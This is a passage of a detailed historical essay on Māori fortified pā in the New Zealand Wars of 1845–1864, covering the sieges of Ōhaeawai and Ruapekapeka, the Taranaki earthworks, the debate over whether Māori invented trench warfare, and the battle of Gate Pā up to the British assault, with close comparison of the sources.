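The British opened fire at eight in the morning on 24 June from about 400 yards, and continued for most of the day with little effect. They then moved guns closer, one battery to within 100 yards of the fence. This did no more damage to the stockade, and the only casualties Cowan mentions at this stage were British. The garrison repaired the fences every night. According to Foy, Despard's guns fired in half-hour spells, so the defenders could shelter during each spell and repair the damage before the next.

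Despard struggled to tell whether the bombardment was working. A ball left only a small hole in the springy flax curtain, which hid the main posts, so from the camp a broken inner palisade looked much like a sound one. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Despard had little intelligence about the defences and had to rely on what he could see. The roofs of the rua looked like mounds of earth. If no one fired back, the defenders might be dead, gone, or waiting underground for the guns to stop.

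The flax hid the inner fence from Despard, but people in his own camp could have described it to him. Before the assault, Nene went to see him with two settlers, Frederick Maning and John Webster. According to Webster, they knew how the pā was built and warned that an attack without a breach would fail with heavy loss. Despard ignored the warning, asked what civilians knew about it, and threatened to arrest them. Nene then said in Māori that Despard was a very stupid person, and Despard ordered the reluctant interpreter to translate. Phillpotts also protested.

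### The assault of 1 July

The 32-pounder opened fire on the morning of 1 July from the lower slope of Puketapu. Its few rounds did not breach the stockade. While everyone was watching the gun, a party from the pā came through the forest and attacked the top of the hill from behind. They drove off Nene's people and a small British guard, shot a soldier, and seized a 6-pounder and the British flag that Nene flew there. Major Cyprian Bridge and the 58th soon retook the hill. But the flag was now flying inside the pā, below a Māori cloak, and when Despard saw it he decided to attack that afternoon.

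Foy treats the raid as bait, which Kawiti laid to provoke an assault on his strongest ground. The raid did have that effect, but the gun was worth attacking for its own sake because it stood on the only hill overlooking the fort. No statement of Kawiti's intentions survives to settle the matter. Foy's theory also depends on Kawiti being able to predict Despard's temper after watching him from inside the pā for only a week.

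Despard chose to attack the north-west corner, which had a bastion on either side. An advance party of 23 was to lead, followed by about 120 men under Major Macpherson and 100 under Bridge. Another 100 waited in reserve. Without the reserve, the storming force was about 243 men, close to the 250 given in *Hero Stories of New Zealand*. An older history quoted in *Notes on Early Life in New Zealand* gives only 200. Nene offered to feint at the back of the pā to draw off some defenders, but Despard refused.

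The troops paraded at three o'clock and waited half an hour in a hollow while the guns fired over them. Corporal William Free of the 58th, who was 20 at the time, described the charge to Cowan more than seventy years later. The men ran uphill in full packs, in four ranks, with their elbows touching and only 23 inches between ranks. At about fifty paces they cheered and rushed forward, and "the whole front of the pa flashed fire". Most of the defenders had held their fire until the soldiers were 20 or 25 yards away. At that distance a smoothbore musket could hardly miss such a dense column. The defenders also fired a length of bullock chain into the column from one of their ship's guns.

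Free saw no defenders. Soldiers stabbed through the fence with bayonets and pulled at it with their hands, and sailors slashed at the vines with cutlasses. The men assigned to carry the axes, ropes and ladders had left everything behind except one ladder. A sailor who climbed it died at the top. Free thought they spent about two and a half minutes at the fence, and five to seven minutes between the order to charge and their return to the hollow. The older history gives ten minutes at the fence. Free was there, but he was very old when he told the story, and probably no one timed the assault.

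Despard blamed the failure on the missing tools, but Cowan doubts they would have changed the result. With axes and grappling hooks, the troops might have pulled down the pekerangi, but they would then have faced the main palisade, with its deep-set posts and loopholes, from three feet away.

### Counting the dead

Cowan reports nearly 40 British killed and 70 wounded. The museum rounds this to 40 and 70, and Te Ara's *Ohaiawai, N.Z. 1 July 1845* gives 41 killed and over 70 wounded. The burials explain much of the difference. On 3 July the garrison let missionaries collect the dead, and the British buried 32 men in one grave and eight in another. They later found several more bodies in the fern, and recovered Captain Grant's only after the garrison had left, so "nearly 40" is probably too low. Some of the wounded also died, and counting them gives a higher total.

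The sources also disagree about what share of the force became casualties. Cowan says a third of the troops engaged, while the older history says half the men. Both are consistent with about 110 casualties. That is 45 per cent of the 243 stormers, a little over half if there were only 200 stormers, and a third only if the total includes the reserve.

Māori losses are much harder to establish. The British found two bodies in the empty pā. Cowan believed the garrison had lost no more than ten killed in the whole siege, but nobody outside the garrison made an exact count. Even if ten defenders were killed, the British lost about four men for each of them.

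### Why the garrison could afford to leave

On the morning after the assault, Despard ordered a retreat to the mission station at Waimate, but he cancelled it when the allied chiefs objected to abandoning the field with the dead unburied. In Cowan's account, the British then brought up more ammunition and fired on and off for the rest of the siege, whereas the museum says shelling resumed on 10 July. According to an NZHistory text reproduced by the University of Waikato, Despard was thinking of withdrawing when his Māori allies told him that Kawiti planned to leave, so he started shelling again to salvage something from the siege. On the morning of 11 July the British found the pā empty, and Despard proclaimed a victory.

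The garrison had gone south to Kaikohe and Tautoro, where they prepared to fight again if the British followed, but the British were too tired and hungry. They spent a few days taking the fort apart, though they could not pull out some of the posts, and marched back to Waimate on 14 July.

European armies usually fortified places they needed to keep, such as ports, river crossings and capitals. Ōhaeawai was important to Pene Taui because it was his home, but it controlled nothing that the British or the other chiefs needed. Its main military value was that the British would attack it. Once that attack had failed, the defenders had little to gain by staying. Building the fort had taken a great deal of labour, and they left behind four guns, one of which a British shot had already wrecked. But they had put more than a hundred soldiers out of action and exhausted Despard's force.

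They also had somewhere else to go. The museum states that Kawiti had started work on a larger pā, Ruapekapeka, during the fighting at Ōhaeawai. Cowan explains that, by custom, Māori usually abandoned a fighting pā after blood had been spilt inside it, so neither the missionaries nor Nene's people were surprised to find Ōhaeawai empty.

For an expendable fort of this kind to work, the garrison has to escape with its people and muskets, and have the food, timber and willing labour to build another. Above all, the enemy has to attack. If the British had ignored Ōhaeawai, or surrounded it and waited, Kawiti's people would have gained very little from all that work.

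### Did the garrison choose to go?

Historians agree that the assault failed, but they disagree about what happened ten days later. Hilliard sets out the two positions in *Wrighting it*, a review of Matthew Wright's *Two Peoples, One Land*. Belich argues that Kawiti won the battle and then abandoned the pā, leaving Despard to occupy an empty fort. Wright argues that Kawiti did not really win, because Despard learned from his mistake and relied on bombardment until the garrison was "blown out of the pa".

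Some evidence supports Wright. The British had more ammunition after 1 July than before it, and the 32-pounder was still in place. The garrison left its cannon behind, which suggests that it could not take everything it wanted. A heavy gun might have made a breach over enough days, and Kawiti would have known it.

The timing counts against the claim that shelling forced the garrison out. The garrison stayed for more than a week after the assault. If Cowan is right, they were under intermittent fire during that time and few of them died. If the NZHistory text is right, Despard resumed the bombardment because he had heard they were leaving, so they had made the decision before the shelling resumed. Despard himself didn't credit his guns. He claimed that the defenders could not face another assault, which is hard to believe when they had just defeated the first one with so few losses.

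Wright also says that Kawiti "effectively admitted" the point, relying on a speech in Cowan's history. Hilliard admires Cowan's book but would not want to depend on it for this. The speech is probably the one Cowan places after the fall of Ruapekapeka in January 1846, when Kawiti was making peace. In it, Kawiti says he has fought the soldiers five times and is satisfied that they are men, not gods. He adds that he would still be in his pā if they had "nothing but muskets, the same as ourselves".

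Even if Cowan's English wording is accurate, Kawiti's remark is weak evidence about Ōhaeawai. He was speaking just after British guns had breached his own pā, Ruapekapeka, and troops had taken it, whereas Ōhaeawai belonged to Pene Taui. The evidence best supports the view that the garrison chose when to leave Ōhaeawai, though the prospect of more heavy shot may have influenced the timing. Kawiti's remark does show that he thought artillery had made the difference by the end of the war.

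## How the design changed, 1845–1863

Ōhaeawai was one of three inland pā that British troops attacked in the north between May 1845 and January 1846, and both sides changed their methods after each attack. When war broke out in Taranaki in 1860, Māori builders replaced much of the timber with earth and put some of the defenders outside the fort.

### Puketutu, May 1845

The British attacked Puketutu, beside Lake Ōmāpere, on 8 May 1845, nearly seven weeks before the siege of Ōhaeawai began. Lieutenant-Colonel William Hulme had landed with about 460 soldiers, marines and volunteers. In *The New Zealand wars*, Cowan quotes an old soldier of the 58th Regiment who had "expected to make short work of Johnny Heke".

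Skirmishes with rival Māori had kept Hōne Heke's people from finishing the fort at Puketutu. According to NZHistory, it had two or three rows of palisades on three sides but was weak at the rear. Balagan's *Battle for Puketutu Pa 8 May 1845*, a page on a hobby history site, describes a square with zigzag corners that let the defenders fire across each other's front. It puts Heke's force at 200 men and Kawiti's at 140. Kawiti hid his men in the bush outside the fort.

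Hulme's marines believed their rockets could demolish a strong stockade, but the rockets did little damage. Hulme then sent in more than 200 men on foot. Keenan's *Battle at Puketutu* describes how Kawiti's men surprised them from the bush and Heke's attacked from another direction. Te Ara's *Origins of the wars* records that Hulme retreated after four hours, leaving 13 dead, and puts the Māori dead at about twice that number.

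The British had learned that rockets would not breach a palisade, so they brought cannon to Ōhaeawai. Kawiti's hidden force had saved an unfinished fort, but most of the Māori dead were probably killed fighting in the open. At Ōhaeawai the garrison fought mainly from behind defences that were complete on every side, and went out only for short raids.

An empty pā was as useful to an enemy as to its builders, unless it stood somewhere that neither side needed. Heke moved to another pā, Te Ahuahu, but while he was away looking for food, Tāmati Wāka Nene and Makoare Te Taonui, who were fighting on the British side, occupied it. On 12 June Heke came back with up to 500 men, but he failed to dislodge them and was badly wounded.

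### Ruapekapeka, December 1845 to January 1846

Kawiti used the five months without fighting after Ōhaeawai to finish Ruapekapeka, "the bats' nest". It stood on a broad ridge in forested hills about 20 kilometres south-east of Kawakawa. In RNZ's *Remembering the Battle of Ruapekapeka Pā* (2026), Pita Tipene, who chairs the trust for the site, says that Kawiti chose it for its wide view and that it also had a good line of fire, water and an escape route. Engineering New Zealand, the engineers' professional body, adds that the pā guarded no border or important route, so Kawiti could abandon it "without qualm". The distance also helped him, since the British would have to drag heavy guns and supplies there.

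The fort was a larger and deeper version of Ōhaeawai, and the British came with a much larger force.

| | Ōhaeawai | Ruapekapeka |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fort | about 91 by 37 metres | about 110 by 80 metres |
| Depth of the main posts | about 1.5 metres | up to almost 3 metres |
| British troops and sailors | about 600 | about 1,160 to 1,300 |
| Māori allies of the Crown | 300 to 400 | 400 to 450 |
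| 32-pounder guns | one, which opened fire on the day of the assault | three, one of which arrived late |

According to NZHistory, the posts were pūriri trunks seven metres long and stood in two rows, or three in places. *Ngā Tohuwhenua Mai Te Rangi*, an aerial study of archaeological sites, describes a perimeter of closely spaced rifle pits, many more pits inside, a bastion on the south side and gun pits at the two northern corners.

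*The Battle of Ruapekapeka*, an account from Kawiti's side in the October 1956 issue of *Te Ao Hou*, describes a line of trenches outside the palisade, with passages leading back to the inner trenches. At Ōhaeawai the firing trench had been behind the fence. Men in an outer trench could meet an attack earlier, or launch one, and then fall back. This account is the main evidence for the outer trench, since the pits visible from the air lie just inside the line of the stockade. It contains some clear mistakes. It lists the Snider, a gun of the 1860s, among the garrison's weapons, and its writer believed Māori had never owned a cannon before, although northern chiefs had been buying them for years.

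The same account compares the rua to calabashes (bottle gourds) buried with the narrow end upwards. Shells were unlikely to fall through the narrow mouth, but it also slowed anyone climbing out, and the writer warns that a surprise attack could have turned the shelters into "mantraps". The builders sank a well 15 feet into the sandstone near the rear, but it may not have supplied enough water. Lieutenant Henry Balneavis of the 58th, who called the fort "a model of engineering", thought after its capture that the garrison had been short of food and water.

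Governor George Grey, who had replaced Robert FitzRoy, watched the siege. According to NZHistory's *Ruapekapeka pā occupied by British forces*, the British took three weeks to move their guns, men and supplies over almost 20 kilometres of rough country. Tipene puts the load at 30 tonnes. Besides the 32-pounders, the British had an 18-pounder, two 12-pounder howitzers, at least one 6-pounder, two rocket tubes and four light brass mortars designed for service in New Zealand.

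This time the British also protected their guns, with a bank and ditch around a position about 300 metres north of the pā. They apparently feared fire from the fort and an attack from the flank. At Ōhaeawai a raiding party had overrun a gun that stood in the open.

Kawiti had two guns, one a 12-pounder carronade. A British gunner wrecked it with his third shot, from about 300 yards. *Te Ao Hou* suggests that the loss may have helped the garrison, because the gun used up scarce powder.

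The bombardment began between 27 and 29 December, depending on the source. It damaged the palisade while the garrison sheltered underground. On 10 January all the guns fired together and made three small breaches. Colonel Despard, again in command, wanted to storm the pā before the garrison could escape. He had ignored similar advice at Ōhaeawai, but this time Grey and the allied Māori talked him out of an assault.

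Early the next morning, a Sunday, one of the Māori allies found the pā nearly empty. Kawiti was still there with about a dozen men, who fired one volley and left. British troops followed them out of the back of the fort and came under fire from the forest. Kawiti's men seemed to be trying to get back in, and withdrew after about four hours of shooting. The official despatches list 14 dead and 27 wounded on the British side. Engineering New Zealand puts the number of Māori killed and wounded at about 30, but the true figure is unknown.

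### Why the pā was almost empty

Three days later the missionary Richard Davis wrote in his diary that most of the garrison had been outside "smoking and playing", because they did not expect fighting on the Sabbath. In later versions they were praying. Davis's account was early but second-hand. Many of the garrison were Christians, but fighting had continued over a Sunday at Ōhaeawai, so they had little reason to expect a truce that day.

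According to *Ngā Tohuwhenua Mai Te Rangi*, the constant shelling had forced most of Kawiti's people to camp behind the fort. This fits Kawiti's remark that he could have held out against muskets alone.

NZHistory raises the possibility that the garrison withdrew to lure the British into an ambush. Kawiti had used the bush this way at Puketutu, and at Ruapekapeka his men fired from prepared breastworks as well as from the trees. But a planned ambush does not easily explain why Kawiti was still inside the fort, or why his men tried to retake it. Some writers think they turned back because they feared he was dead.

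These explanations overlap. The most likely sequence is that the guns made the front of the pā too dangerous, most of the garrison moved to the southern slope, where they could either fight or leave, and the British entered sooner than expected.

### A victory on paper?

Grey and Despard proclaimed a "brilliant success", and Despard wrote that his men had "carried by assault" a fort that about a dozen people were holding. Belich calls such claims "paper victories". *The First Taranaki War* (Hill, 2013), a thesis critical of Belich, explains that he means the British turned a failure into a success in their reports.

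Despard's description was false, but the British had breached and occupied the strongest pā in the north, with far fewer casualties than at Ōhaeawai. The Department of Conservation's *Fortifications of the New Zealand Wars*, by the archaeologist Nigel Prickett, counts it as the only one they took of the three inland pā they attacked. But they had spent more than a month hauling guns and besieging a place of no strategic value, and the garrison had escaped.

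The terms of peace also suggest a limited victory. Heke and Kawiti met Nene at Kawakawa and agreed on a settlement, which, according to NZHistory, Grey had little choice but to accept. Grey pardoned Heke and Kawiti and confiscated no land. He needed his troops in the south, where trouble was growing, and Tipene adds that the Crown's Māori allies had advised against taking land. By tradition, Kawiti told Grey, "If you have had enough, then I have had enough." Leask writes that the British kept only a token force in the area from 1846 to 1857.

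Kawiti had his own reasons to stop fighting, since his men had crops to tend and the British had shown that they could bring heavy guns to a remote ridge and break a palisade. The fall of Ruapekapeka was a real but small British success, and it ended a war that neither side had clearly won.

### How the designs travelled

Te Rangihaeata built Mātai-taua, his pā near Wellington, in the middle of 1846. It had many of the features Kawiti had used a few months earlier at Ruapekapeka, more than 800 kilometres away. Simons cites reports that runners carried news of the new designs through the island. In the interior, the missionary Richard Taylor saw neat fern-stalk models of the pā at Ōhaeawai. Messengers from the north had made them to show how its defenders had won, long before settlers in the south heard about the battle.

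A model of this kind could show where the fences and trenches went, and veterans could explain why they were put there and which parts had failed. Some accounts place Pene Taka Tuaia, who laid out Gate Pā near Tauranga in 1864, in the northern fighting almost twenty years earlier. Simons also asks whether Te Rangihaeata's people had studied the forts that settlers and soldiers had been building at Wellington since 1843. They may have learned from both the northern fighting and the Wellington forts, but the resemblance between two pā cannot show how much came from each.

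Builders did not use the new design everywhere. In the Puketapu feud between Māori groups in North Taranaki in the 1850s, most of the 19 pā were villages whose people had strengthened existing fences. The defenders had little reason to dig deep shelters because their enemies had no siege guns.

### Taranaki, 1860–61

Te Kohia, the first pā of the Taranaki war, was small and took little work to build. Belich says Te Rangitāke's people put it up in a single night. It was L-shaped, and according to Cowan, whom Hill quotes, each arm was 110 feet long and 33 feet wide, with a double palisade and trenches mostly roofed with timber, fern and earth. British guns fired on it on 17 March 1860, and the garrison of about a hundred slipped away before the next dawn. The British lost two dead and two wounded.

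At Kaipopo, south of New Plymouth, the builders left out the stockade. On 28 March two British columns, one of regulars and one of settler militia, marched towards the area, and most of the Māori force went down into the gullies to fight them. Near dusk Captain Peter Cracroft of HMS *Niger* arrived with about 60 men. They charged up the hill from a direction the defenders were not watching and got into the pā, where officers fired revolvers along the trenches.

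Historians dispute what they found there. Cracroft reported 16 bodies inside and others on the road. Belich considers the pā practically empty and the battle "a classic example" of a paper victory. Hill objects that this view relies heavily on Morgan Grace, who reached New Zealand in June 1860 and wrote down an unnamed soldier's story some 30 years later. Belich also accepts a clergyman's view that Kaipopo merely marked a claim to land. A geomagnetic survey, which detects buried ditches by their effect on the magnetic field, has since revealed a well-designed fort with escape trenches at the back.

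The survey shows what Kaipopo was for, but not how many people were in it that evening. Cracroft had a motive to report a high body count, and he counted in the dark. Local Māori still maintain that the pā was empty. Hill thinks there may have been as few as 20 defenders. A small garrison that was badly defeated fits most of the evidence, including the general Māori withdrawal the next day.

Kaipopo exposed the weakness of a fort without a fence, because nothing stopped the sailors from running straight into the trenches. The palisades at Ōhaeawai had held the storming party in front of the defenders' muskets for more than two minutes. The defeat at Kaipopo did not rule out the design, because it owed a good deal to surprise and to the absence of most of the fighters. The Department of Conservation catalogue treats Kaipopo as a forerunner of Ōrākau and Gate Pā.

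The defenders did much better on 27 June at Puketakauere, near Waitara. Hapurona, who commanded for Te Rangitāke, held two pā about 200 metres apart, Puketakauere and Onukukaitara. Swamps, gullies and high fern surrounded them, and winter rain had swollen the rivers. Hapurona put men in concealed rifle pits and ambush positions outside the forts. Hill suggests that the flag flying over Puketakauere may have been there to draw the British guns.

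Major Thomas Nelson divided his force and sent one party to cut off the garrison's escape. From the high ground, Hapurona's people could watch the whole force approach. The party sent to cut off the escape floundered in a swamp, ran into a large Māori force and broke. The troops advancing on the pā came under fire from the rifle pits on their flank, and then men from Onukukaitara attacked them. The Māori who had won in the swamp joined the attack, and the British fled, leaving their wounded behind.

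Colonel Charles Gold had set out from New Plymouth with another column but turned back at the flooded Waiongana Stream, and many settlers blamed him. Hill thinks Gold could have changed little, because Nelson had already split his force on ground he had not properly scouted. Hill quotes Belich, who stresses that the British did not know part of the position was fortified.

The rifle pits were the important change in design. In the north, flanking fire had come from bastions on the palisade, which a gunner could see and aim at. According to the Department of Conservation catalogue, Māori first placed pits in front of a pā and to its sides, or used them without a pā at all, in Taranaki in 1860. Troops who attacked the fort now exposed their own flanks to people they had not seen, and a shell that hit one pit harmed only the few men in it. The pits worked best on rough ground, with men who could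 move quickly between them. They did not guarantee success, and in November the British beat a Waikato force at Māhoetahi, a few miles away.

The defeat at Puketakauere brought Major General Thomas Pratt from Australia to take command, and he began digging towards pā instead of charging them. Ngāti Maniapoto and Waikato fighters went home with experience of the Taranaki fortifications. In 1863 the Kīngitanga dug much longer lines, called barrier pā, to block the British advance into the Waikato.

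### Less timber, more earth

Prickett identifies the move from stockades to earthworks as the main innovation of these years. The largest posts at Ruapekapeka were seven metres long and 30 centimetres thick, and judging by the density of green pūriri, each probably weighed about half a tonne. People had to fell each tree, haul it to the ridge, dig a hole up to three metres deep and stand it upright, whereas a man digging a trench could throw the soil straight onto the bank beside him. The Department of Conservation catalogue lists about 30 pā from the year-long First Taranaki War, far more than Māori could have built on the scale of Ruapekapeka.

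Earthworks also gave gunners less to hit. The palisade at Ruapekapeka stood about four metres above the ground, while a shot aimed slightly too high would pass over a one-metre bank. By the 1860s the British had rifled guns, which were more accurate than those of 1846, so a tall fence was less worth building.

Even so, Māori continued to build stockades. Tauranga Ika, which Tītokowaru's people built in South Taranaki during his war of 1868–69, resembled Ruapekapeka in scale and layout, according to the Department of Conservation catalogue. Its builders still chose tall timber palisades after more than twenty years of innovation. A palisade could stop a rush, which a low earthwork might fail to do, as at Kaipopo, and a large garrison with good timber and enough time could build one. Māori builders had a growing range of designs and chose among them to suit the ground, the available labour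 and the enemy's guns.

### Did Māori invent trench warfare?

Belich wrote in 1986 that Gate Pā would have done well as "a tiny section of the Ypres Salient", part of the First World War's Western Front, and that Māori "were the first to develop this system of war". Many New Zealanders now believe that pā were the model for the trenches of 1914–18. Simons calls this belief a myth. The military historian Christopher Pugsley disputed Belich's interpretation of the wars in what Hilliard calls a "long-running guerrilla campaign".

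The gunfighter pā raises three separate questions: whether Māori developed it independently, whether they did so before anyone else, and whether European armies copied them.

The view that Māori invented the design independently is well supported. They were already skilled at earthworks, and they developed much of the design before they fought Britain. Simons adds that people under fire naturally take cover in the ground, and that European axes and shovels made the work faster. Europeans may have given some advice, but no one has identified a European plan that Kawiti followed.

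The claim that Māori were the first to fight from trenches is much weaker, and the example of Vauban, the seventeenth-century French engineer, is enough to refute it. His besiegers dug zigzag trenches towards a fortress and linked them with long trenches parallel to its walls. *Did Maori invent trench warfare* (colinxy, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, uses Vauban as its main counter-example. It also mistakenly cites the Crimean War of the 1850s as an earlier case, though that war began years after Ruapekapeka.

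Belich's phrase "this system of war" could refer more narrowly to a quickly built field fort whose garrison shelters underground during heavy shelling, then comes up to shoot the attacking infantry. Vauban's trenches mainly served attackers, so they do not disprove the narrower claim. But establishing it would require comparing field defences around the world, and the log stockades that British troops met in Burma in 1824 suggest that at least some elements were older.

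The claim of influence has some basis in fact. British officers surveyed Ruapekapeka twice after its capture, and Balneavis made a model of it that was shown at the Great Exhibition in London in 1851. Leask records that Army Headquarters and the Royal Engineers at Chatham wanted detailed plans of pā, especially after Ōhaeawai. In 1853 Thomas Collinson, an engineer officer who had served in New Zealand, published a long paper on the operations there in his corps's professional journal.

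Engineering New Zealand also claims that the British used this knowledge "in the Crimea in 1853" and that it led to the trenches of the First World War. RNZ repeated the claim in 2026, and a publisher's synopsis of a book on Māori forts, carried by the bookseller Blackwell's, also asserts a strong influence on the First World War. The 1853 date is wrong, because British troops did not land in the Crimea until September 1854. They were mostly besiegers there, digging approach trenches towards Sevastopol in a tradition that went back to Vauban. Engineers may well have read about pā before they sailed, but Engineering New Zealand and RNZ cite no manual, order or letter showing that anyone applied the lesson.

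The link between pā and the trenches of 1914 is weaker still. Simons thinks the difference in scale between a single pā and a 400-mile front makes the comparison almost meaningless. Engineering New Zealand itself says the machine gun forced armies underground. French and German soldiers also dug in, though their armies had never fought Māori.

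## The battle of Gate Pā, April 1864

In January 1864, six months after British troops invaded the Waikato, Governor Grey sent about 600 soldiers and several warships to Tauranga, a harbour on the east coast. Ngāi Te Rangi and their neighbours had been sending men, food and weapons across the hills to the Kīngitanga. Simons's *Overview* describes the expedition as a blockade of that route. It was also meant as a diversion, according to a letter from the Native Secretary in NZETC's *The Story Of Gate Pa, April 29th, 1864*, a collection of documents and recollections. The diversion worked. Te Ara's *Gate Pā, Tauranga* records that the Tauranga men in the Waikato went home as soon as they heard that troops had landed.

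Ministers wanted more than a blockade. In their memorandum of 19 January, on NZETC, they told the commander to occupy the mission station at Te Papa and seize crops and cattle on the west side of the harbour, but to leave the east side alone because the people there had not joined the war. Thomas Smith, the government's civil commissioner at Tauranga, tried to get these instructions suspended. Colonel Henry Greer, who later took command of the camp, had orders not to attack anyone. The historian Vincent O'Malley writes in Unsettling's *Pukehinahina (Gate Pā), 29 April 1864* (2025) that ministers were known to covet the fertile land around the harbour.

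Many local Māori took the landing as a sign of war. Rāwiri Puhirake, the Ngāi Te Rangi chief who led them, had several pā strengthened and tried to tempt the troops into attacking one. Hēnare Taratoa, a former mission teacher, wrote to the colonel, probably on Puhirake's behalf. *Ngā ritenga pai* (Paterson, 2023) describes the letter as listing British offences and challenging the British to fight on 1 April. The British did not come that day. On 16 April Puhirake's people started building a new pā on a ridge called Pukehinahina, about five kilometres from the British camp, where the mission's land met Māori land. The soldiers called it the Gate Pā, after a gate on the boundary. This provocation succeeded, and Lieutenant-General Duncan Cameron, who commanded the British forces in New Zealand, arrived on 21 April with another 1,200 men and more artillery.

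### The code of conduct

The challenge came with a set of rules for the fighting, dated 28 March. Māori would spare a soldier who turned the butt of his musket or the hilt of his sword towards them, whether or not he was wounded. They would capture a soldier they met travelling unarmed and hand him over to the law. They would not harm a soldier who fled to a priest's house, even if he still had his gun. They would also not harm unarmed Pākehā (Europeans), women or children. The copy Grey sent to London, which is on the National Library of New Zealand site, describes the rules as "binding laws for Tauranga". Grey took them as evidence that Christian teaching was changing how Māori fought. According to O'Malley, the British officers ignored the letter.

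Most modern accounts credit the rules to Taratoa, an Anglican, but the copy sent to London ends with five other names and the words "Or rather by all the Catholics at Tauranga". Paterson notes that Horatio Robley, a British lieutenant who fought at Gate Pā, attributed the document to Catholic chiefs, while the soldier and interpreter Gilbert Mair attributed it to Taratoa. Simons, in *The Rules at the Battles of Gate Pa and Te Ranga, 1864*, thinks that Taratoa wrote it out for several chiefs, including Puhirake. He also points to a possible model from Taranaki in 1861, where a missionary named Wilson, alarmed that Māori had killed captured soldiers, had urged them to treat the wounded humanely, exchange prisoners and respect flags of truce. Puhirake reportedly proposed laws of war at Tauranga the following year. Several people apparently worked on the idea over three years, so it may not be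 possible to name a single author.

### The fort at Pukehinahina

Pene Taka Tuaia, a veteran of the Northern War, designed the fort. An archaeologist digging beside the site in 2014 told the *Bay of Plenty Times* that only parts of it survived under later soil (Bateson, 2014, *Dig to reveal battle remnants*). The best record is the measured plan that Colonel Mould published in 1869, which is reproduced in Prickett's *Maori Casualties at Pukehinahina (Gate Pa), 29 April 1864*. The plan shows a large and a small redoubt joined by a trench, which continued on both sides to the swamp or harbour. The line closed a neck of land about 500 yards wide, so troops coming from Te Papa had to attack it or wade round it.

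According to NZHistory, the main redoubt was about 80 metres long and 18 metres wide. The Cyclopedia of New Zealand, on NZETC, gives 70 yards by 30, or 64 metres by 27. The difference may come from measuring to different edges. The main redoubt contained three lines of trenches, roofed with timber and heaped with earth. A ditch and bank led to the smaller redoubt, which had two lines of covered trenches behind a light fence. The trenches zigzagged, so a soldier who got into one could not fire along it.

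The builders dug many small rua instead of a few large ones. If 200 people shared ten shelters, a shell that broke through one roof could kill 20. If they shared fifty shelters with the same total roof area, a gunner would be about as likely to hit a roof, but the hit could kill only four. Small shelters took more digging. They also left the inside of the fort full of holes and passages, which proved very important.

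The fence was poor because timber was scarce on the ridge. An account on Papers Past describes it as "merely a screen" of mānuka sticks and flax stalks. Cameron called the redoubt "well palisaded" and its fence a formidable obstacle, but he was explaining a defeat and had reason to overstate the fence's strength. His guns destroyed a large part of the fence in a day. The defenders could fire through openings near the ground, about five paces apart.

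NZHistory puts the garrison at about 250, with 200 in the main redoubt, and Simons puts it at about 230. A wounded prisoner, Te Reweti, told Smith the morning after the battle that there had been fewer than 200. Smith thought the place could not have held more, and Prickett prefers this figure because the larger ones rest on recollections from decades later. Most of the defenders were Ngāi Te Rangi. About 30 people of Koheriki, a hapū of Ngāti Paoa, made up most of the smaller redoubt's garrison. They had double-barrelled shotguns and old flintlock muskets, and every man carried a tomahawk.

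### The march round the rear

Cameron had about 1,700 men. On 28 April his guns shelled the fort for an hour in the afternoon, and after dark he staged a false attack on its front while Greer took the 68th Regiment round behind it. According to Greer's report, in the same NZETC collection, his men left camp at a quarter to seven with a day's cooked rations. They crossed three-quarters of a mile of mud, nearly knee-deep and passable only at low tide, within musket range of a shore the Māori held. By ten they were lying on a ridge beyond the mud, where they found the remains of watch fires; the pickets had apparently gone back to help against the false attack. At three in the morning, in rain, Greer stopped about 1,000 yards behind the pā, close enough to hear people talking inside.

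At daybreak he posted a chain of sentries across the rear. The garrison was singing and making speeches and did not seem to know it was surrounded. It had lost its water supply and could no longer leave in daylight.

### The bombardment

The guns opened fire at about seven on 29 April and continued, with short breaks, until four in the afternoon. Osborne, in *Context*, lists 15 of them, at ranges of 350 to 800 yards. They were five Armstrong guns (one 110-pounder, two 40-pounders and two 6-pounders), two 24-pounder howitzers, two eight-inch mortars and six small Coehorn mortars.

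The Armstrong, the modern weapon on the field, loaded at the breech and had a grooved barrel that spun a long shell, making it fly further and straighter than a round ball. This was of limited use at Gate Pā. NZHistory reports that the range was too short for the big guns to fire accurately, that some shots missed the fort altogether, and that, according to one account, the 68th, behind the pā, were in more danger than the defenders. Greer partly confirms this, saying that shell splinters fell around his men all day and that he had to move some out of the places that were getting more than their share. The shells' flat path probably explains this, since a shell that just cleared a low bank would keep going down the far slope. Cameron called the shooting excellent but singled out the howitzers, which fired in a higher arc.

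One of the smallest Armstrong guns did the most obvious damage because of its position. At about noon, soldiers hauled this 6-pounder across a swamp to high ground on the garrison's left, where it could fire along the defences instead of across them. Cameron reported that it forced the defenders to abandon that side. He probably meant the outlying trench, because people were still holding the smaller redoubt four hours later.

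Hōri Ngātai, a Ngāi Te Rangi man of about 25, was in the main redoubt. He described the day to a Wellington audience in 1903, and Te Papa (2024) prints long extracts from his account. He said the parapets crumbled and exploding shells smothered people with earth, which the rain turned to mud. Some of the dead had been standing in the open. Ngātai remembered a shell killing a minister who was leading prayers, and another, hours later, killing Te Wano, a tohunga (ritual expert), as he recited karakia (traditional prayers) from an exposed position. Hēni Te Kiri Karamū, the only woman who stayed for the fight, said the first shell killed two lay readers.

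Pae Korokī's *Ngāi Te Rangi and the Battle of Pukehinahina (Gate Pā)*, a page in the Tauranga City Libraries' online archive, gives the weight of shot and shell as 30 tons, and as about twenty times more per square yard than the British fired at the Somme in 1916. Thirty tons would average about 39 pounds per square yard of the main redoubt if every shell had landed inside it, but many did not. The figure for Gate Pā also looks very high because the target was small, while the Somme bombardment covered miles of front.

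NZHistory estimates that shellfire killed at most 15 of the 250 defenders, or 6 per cent, which works out to two tons of metal for each death. The real figure was probably lower. Smith saw 19 bodies laid out the next morning and reported that shot or shell had killed no more than four or five of them. Prickett thinks roughly 30 Māori died in the battle. If shellfire killed the same share of them, it killed about eight.

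### The assault

By four o'clock the guns had broken down much of the fence and opened a gap in the parapet at one corner of the main redoubt. No defenders were visible, and a rumour spread through the British lines that the garrison was slipping out at the back. When a rocket signalled that the attack was about to start, Greer moved his men closer to the rear of the pā.

Commander George Hay led 150 sailors and marines, and Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Booth led 150 men of the 43rd Regiment. The two groups attacked together, four abreast, which Pugsley calls a "clumsy formation". Major Ryan's detachment of 170 spread out in front to keep down fire from the rifle pits, and 300 more sailors, marines and soldiers followed as a reserve.

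The storming party came under fire as it advanced. Cameron says the ground protected the men and they reached the breach with little loss, whereas NZHistory quotes a description of "very sharp fire" almost as soon as they moved. They got in fairly easily, and Ngātai, whose account NZETC also prints, agrees that they soon held most of the larger redoubt.

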